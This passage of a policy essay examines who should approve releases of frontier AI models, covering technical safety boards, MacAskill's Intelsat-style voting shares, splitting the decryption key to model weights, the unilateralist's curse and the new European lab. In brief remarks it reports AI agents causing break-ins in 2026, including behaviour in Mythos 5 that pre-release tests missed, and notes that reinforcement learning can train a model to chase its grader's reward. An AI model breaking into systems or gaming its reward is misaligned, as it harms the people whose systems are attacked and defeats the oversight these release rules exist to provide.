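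The physicists on that panel were not full members of the committee and could only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse also concludes from this that the board for an AGI project should consist of technical experts with full membership, and that Congress should pass a law making its decisions binding. The closest existing models are two American bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president appoints up to five experts to the safety board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. But the Department of Energy can reject the board's recommendations as long as it replies to them. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, make rules that reactor owners have to follow.

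A simple majority of the board could make decisions that are easy to reverse, while more consequential ones would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board power over training and internal use, not public release, but the same voting rule would suit release well. A simple majority could open a hosted pilot, because the lab can close it again, while publishing the weights would need a supermajority.

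If this board moved from Washington to an international lab, states would have to decide who appoints it. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of people qualified to serve on the nuclear safety board, and states could also copy that feature. An international group of scientific academies could keep the list, and member states would choose board members from it for fixed terms, with a limit on the number from any one country.

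Finding qualified people would be harder than it is for reactors, because the field hasn't settled what counts as expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so a long list of machine-learning papers is a poor qualification by itself. Few people have the right experience, and many of them will have worked for the lab or tested models for one of its suppliers.

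Even a well-chosen technical board has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. ARIA required its non-profit to have a different kind of board, whose only job was to make sure that such decisions served society. Its members would not have to weigh a refusal against a product deadline, but they would still be part of the organisation they were supposed to restrain.

A lab could use both kinds of board, with the technical board estimating how likely a release is to cause serious harm and the other deciding whether the benefits justify the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar separation, drawing on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council about hazardous chemicals. The report warned that when people estimate a risk and decide what to do about it in the same process, the decision they want can distort the estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further than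 the report and assign the estimating to a team with no other responsibility.

Member states have the best claim to decide whether a risk is acceptable, since their citizens will bear part of it. CFG would make a Member Representative Board the guardian of its proposed CERN for AI. But states are slow, particularly if all of them have to agree. For a planned European lab, CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* recommends boards that mix technical and political members and rely less on consensus.

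A separate regulator could admit states that have no share in the lab, and could hire testers whose careers don't depend on the lab. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 employees overseeing 54 power plants, so its inspectors can compare one operator with another. A regulator overseeing a single frontier lab would have nothing to compare it with. It would get most of its information from the lab, and the lab would be the obvious place for its staff to look for better-paid jobs. The regulator could reduce this dependence by also testing models from commercial developers.

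### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

Under MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, member states would decide whether to release a model. The plan is named after Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated according to equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

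The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Other governments, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries can vote, so the voting power of the United States depends on who buys those shares.

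The plan is also unclear about whether non-members can vote with the 10%. It ties votes to equity, which suggests that countries in good standing can vote with their shares. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, which suggests that non-members have no vote. The table gives the US share of the votes under both readings, assuming that non-members hold all of the 10%.

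| Who buys the 23% | US share if the 10% votes | US share if the 10% doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% (52 of 77) | 77.6% (52 of 67) |
| Countries buy 1 point, companies 22 | 66.7% (52 of 78) | 76.5% (52 of 68) |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% (52 of 88.5) | 66.2% (52 of 78.5) |
| Countries buy all of it | 52% (52 of 100) | 57.8% (52 of 90) |

If companies buy the whole 23%, the United States passes the two-thirds test alone. To prevent this, other countries would have to buy just over one percentage point of the equity on the first reading, or more than eleven on the second. Unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total, the United States would also have two-thirds at the start, before any of the 23% was sold.

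The major decisions in the draft treaty include rejecting an applicant that has the money and accepts the rules, declaring that a country is not in good standing, and amending the treaty. A government with two-thirds of the votes could therefore keep its control by rejecting an applicant whose purchase would end it.

Of the voting rules, only the requirement that six of the nine founders also consent prevents this. Under that rule, the United States needs five other founders to agree to any major decision, and any four founders can block one. But MacAskill includes the requirement only in his summary of the plan. The draft treaty in the same document requires two-thirds of the votes and doesn't mention the founders' consent. This is probably an oversight, since he expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, but in a signed treaty it would decide who controls the weights.

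The other members together can never hold more than 48% of the votes, so they couldn't pass even an ordinary decision against the United States. Withdrawing a model is an ordinary decision because it isn't on the draft's list of major ones. The United States could therefore take a faulty model offline by itself, but the other members couldn't do so if it objected.

MacAskill defends the US majority as realistic because he thinks Washington would never join on equal terms and the likely alternative is American domination with no foreign votes. That is a fair reason to give the United States most of the votes on ordinary business, but not to base the two-thirds threshold on voting shares alone. If the treaty required two-thirds of all equity, whoever held it, the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders, with a combined 15%, could supply enough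 votes by themselves, but only if all eight agreed.

### Splitting the key to the weights

A voting rule has little effect if one government can enter a data centre and copy the model's weights. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people. It is simplest to leave the encrypted file whole and split the key. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The lab draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and find the 7, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis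 anywhere.

To require six of the nine founders, the lab uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Five founders who pool their points learn nothing about the key, provided the lab uses a form of arithmetic that leaves no partial clues. The remaining founders can still open the file if three lose their points or refuse to cooperate, but not if four do.

This would enforce the founders' consent much better than a treaty clause, but it would protect only the encrypted copy. The company that trains the model has the weights in readable form during training, and an employee could save a copy before the company encrypts them. The lab also has to decrypt a model to run it, because computing on encrypted weights so far works only for very small models. Chips could keep the readable weights sealed inside them, but the founders would then have to trust the chips' designers and whoever runs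 the data centre. MacAskill's proposal would put half the project's data centres in the United States.

Running a model and exporting it should require separate permissions. The founders could authorise approved machines to decrypt a specific version for three months, which would allow hosted access without a new vote each day. Exporting a decrypted copy from those machines would require six founders to use their key shares again. Once someone publishes that copy, the shares can no longer control who uses the model.

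MacAskill's plan would also give the leaders of all nine founders access to the kill switches. If each leader could stop everything alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the project would have a 17% chance per year of at least one mistaken shutdown. Perhaps a single founder should be able to stop new uses for a day, and three founders should be able to extend the stop. The draft treaty leaves out the kill switches, the split weights and the founders' consent.

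### How many people should have to agree

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, explain why it is dangerous to let any one of several well-meaning people act alone. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The outcome depends on the most optimistic person in the group, who is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

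The effect grows with the size of the group. Suppose nine judges look at an unsafe model and each has an independent 10% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that all nine refuse is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If any one of them can release the model, it gets out 61% of the time. If six must agree, the chance is the sum of the probabilities that exactly six, seven, eight or nine make the mistake:

84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.000064

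That is about 0.006%, or one unsafe model in 15,500. The numbers 84, 36 and 9 are how many ways there are to choose six, seven and eight judges from nine.

Almost no real panel would do this well, because its members would mostly read the same safety case and test results. The third column of the table assumes that each judge still makes a mistake 10% of the time, but that half of those mistakes come from a shared report that misleads all nine judges in one case out of 20. The last column assumes that each judge independently approves a safe model 80% of the time.

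| Approvals needed, out of nine | Chance of releasing an unsafe model if mistakes are independent | The same, if a shared report misleads everyone in 5% of cases | Chance of releasing a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 42% | Almost 100% |
| Five | 0.09% | 5% | 98% |
| Six | 0.006% | 5% | 91% |
| Nine | One in a billion | 5% | 13% |

When governments all rely on the same report, requiring nine approvals instead of five makes the public almost no safer and blocks nearly all the safe models. Nine careful governments reading Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 would all have missed the behaviour behind its later break-ins.

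A lab gains more from a second source of evidence than from a tenth judge. Suppose two teams design and run their own tests, and each misses the danger in one case out of 20. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it in only one case out of 400. The misses won't be completely unrelated, so the teams should use different methods. For example, one could study records of real work while the other retrains the model for misuse.

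Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Decision-makers can discuss the decision and pool what they know, each can distrust their own judgement when it is unusually favourable, or they can all defer to the group or to an institution. On a release panel, discussion may let one confident member persuade the others to share a mistake. If members write down their verdicts and reasons before they meet, they can still learn from the discussion, and an auditor can see who changed their mind.

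The calculation also assumes that all nine judges want the same thing. A government might vote against a safe model because its companies sell a competing one, or approve a dangerous model in exchange for a concession on fishing rights. No threshold solves both problems, because a low one lets a few careless states release a model and a high one lets every state demand something in return for its vote. Requiring written reasons would make such bargains somewhat harder to hide.

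### Other labs and other agreements

Requiring six approvals within one lab doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse if ten other developers can build an equally capable model, because any one of them can still release theirs. An agreement that covers every developer would deal with this, but the proposals for one differ considerably on how to handle releases.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement for a halt that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Members would track AI chips and verify what they are used for, because they wouldn't trust each other. People could keep using existing, safe applications. There would then be few new frontier models to release, and the important decision would be when to lift the limits. Since the draft gives China a leading role from the beginning, neither China nor the United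 States could make that decision for the other as easily as under a plan with an American majority. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, emphasizes research transparency. Transparency could give a panel some of the separate evidence it needs to decide on a release, since outside scientists could find a flaw that the lab's own reviewers missed. It would also weaken the secrecy that MAGIC was designed to keep, and could give competitors the methods for building the model. A lab could share its safety tests, its forecasts and their results while protecting its training methods.

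Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a pooled lab, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit research lab "based on open science", with more than €1 billion to start. Founding private partners, including the retail group Schwarz's technology arm and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running day and night.

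Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and says operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The lab should have written release rules by then, because several of its aims call for different rules. Open science favours publishing models as well as papers. The lab is also supposed to produce new European companies, whose founders will want to take the technology with them. Companies that have put in hundreds of millions of euros may expect early access.

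The lab's non-profit status should make it easier to withhold models. In its advice on the planned European lab, CFG argued that a public-private non-profit would be under less pressure to "release or perish" than commercial labs are. CFG also expected the lab to hand projects over once private investors were ready to fund them. Each handover would be a release decision, even if it were called a technology transfer, because a new company that receives the weights could host, sell or publish the model.

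Early in 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on plans for a non-profit European lab that would begin with agents, reinforcement learning, physical AI and world models. Agents with tools caused the break-ins of 2026, and reinforcement learning can train a model to do whatever its grader rewards. This research makes it more urgent for the lab to decide who may approve internal use of its models as well as their release.

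The new European lab has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Like the physicists of 1945, its members are advisers. Anyone assessing the lab would need to know whether any body can refuse a release over the objections of both management and investors, and whether that refusal would still bind a start-up that leaves with a model.

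### What refusal does for those inside

Member states can still use a model that the lab decides not to release. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, they can protect their own networks first and may be able to break into other people's. If it is unusually good at research, their companies may get the first patents. Member states may therefore vote against release to keep these advantages while citing caution, and outsiders who never see the evidence can't tell whether caution was the real reason.

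The danger of concentrated power is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting several countries involved. He argues that each member will fear being overpowered by the others and so will demand checks on them. He also thinks the typical leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want to be a dictator than a single leader chosen at random. The draft treaty treats limits on the AI's basic instructions as a major decision. Its example of such a limit is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

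These checks mostly protect the members from each other. They would do less to protect people elsewhere if all the members agreed to exploit their lead. They also don't remove the risk from whoever builds the model. The project would contract that work out to one or more firms, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose engineers would know better than any government how to secretly copy or change the model.

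The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say. Other countries in good standing could use the hosted models that the project chose to open, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Countries that lost their good standing could no longer take part in AI-related trade. China could join and buy equity, but it wouldn't be a founder.

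Half of the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing would be split equally among them and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the equity, but a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment in the project. India could buy more, but a poor country with a small population couldn't buy enough for a seat. Since the members decide who is in good standing, a country that complained about a release could put its own access at risk.

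Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) cites this as evidence that people outside Europe control its access to frontier AI, and concludes that Europe should treat open-source AI as a strategic priority. An international lab that gave outsiders no say in its decisions would push other governments towards the same conclusion, and some of them would build or publish their own models with fewer precautions.

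The lab can weaken the incentive to hoard models. Members should need the technical board's approval to use a withheld model themselves, and an auditor should keep the record of what they asked it. Results such as medicines and repairs to common software should go to everyone at the same time. Every refusal to release a model should expire after a set period, perhaps six months, unless the board finds that the danger remains. States outside the lab could also nominate some of the regulator's testers, who would see the evidence behind a refusal even if their governments didn't.

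### A sample division of roles

No single body in the first table does well on all four qualities, so a lab should divide the work among several bodies. The times and numbers below are illustrative.

| Role | Who has it | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | The head of the lab, by name | Ask for a particular kind of access to one version of a model, with a safety case and any written dissent from staff | Begin access while the review continues |
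| Review | The regulator's testers and a second, outside team | Run their own tests and file separate reports before reading each other's | Take part in the vote |
| Judge safety | A technical board of nine | Approve hosted access with five votes, or a transfer of weights with six | Consider profits, prestige or military advantage |
| Accept the risk | Member states | Approve general public access or a transfer of weights by two-thirds of all equity and six of nine founders | Overrule the board when it finds a model unsafe |
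| Release the key | The nine founders, each with one share | Use their shares after both approvals | Decrypt the weights with fewer than six shares |
| Halt | Any engineer on duty, for a day; the regulator, for two weeks; the technical board, for longer | Stop training, internal use or hosted access | Recall weights that have left the lab |
| Hear appeals | Three people who took no part in the decision | Send a decision back with reasons, within 30 days | Order a release |

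Suppose the head of the lab asks to let 50 hospitals use a hosted model. Both teams test the model, and five board members can approve the pilot. The member states don't vote, because the lab can end the pilot within an hour. If the lab later wants to give the weights to a national health service, it has to submit a new safety case, win six votes on the board and then persuade the member states. The member states can't overrule the board if it refuses.

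This gives the board a lot of power to reject safe models by mistake. With the 80% approval rate assumed earlier, a board that needs six votes to approve a release would reject about one safe model in eleven, and the states might then reject some of those that passed. The remedy is to appeal to a panel. The panel can't order a release, because that would create another way for one optimistic body to let a dangerous model out. But it can require a new vote if it finds that the board ignored a test or used a stricter standard than it had announced.

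Staff need a way to object that doesn't end their careers. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions, a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection and must try to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. An international lab should let staff appeal against an approval, and let states outside the agreement appeal against an approval or a halt. A halt should stay in force while the panel considers an appeal against it.

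The weak point in an emergency may be the time it takes to reach someone with authority. In 1959 the US government set up a special system for urgent intelligence, and within a year the time needed to get a critical warning to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises in delivering such a message in under ten minutes. An international lab would have to reach officials in several time zones and languages, so before it opens the first pilot it should run the same exercise at an hour when it is three in the morning in at least one capital.
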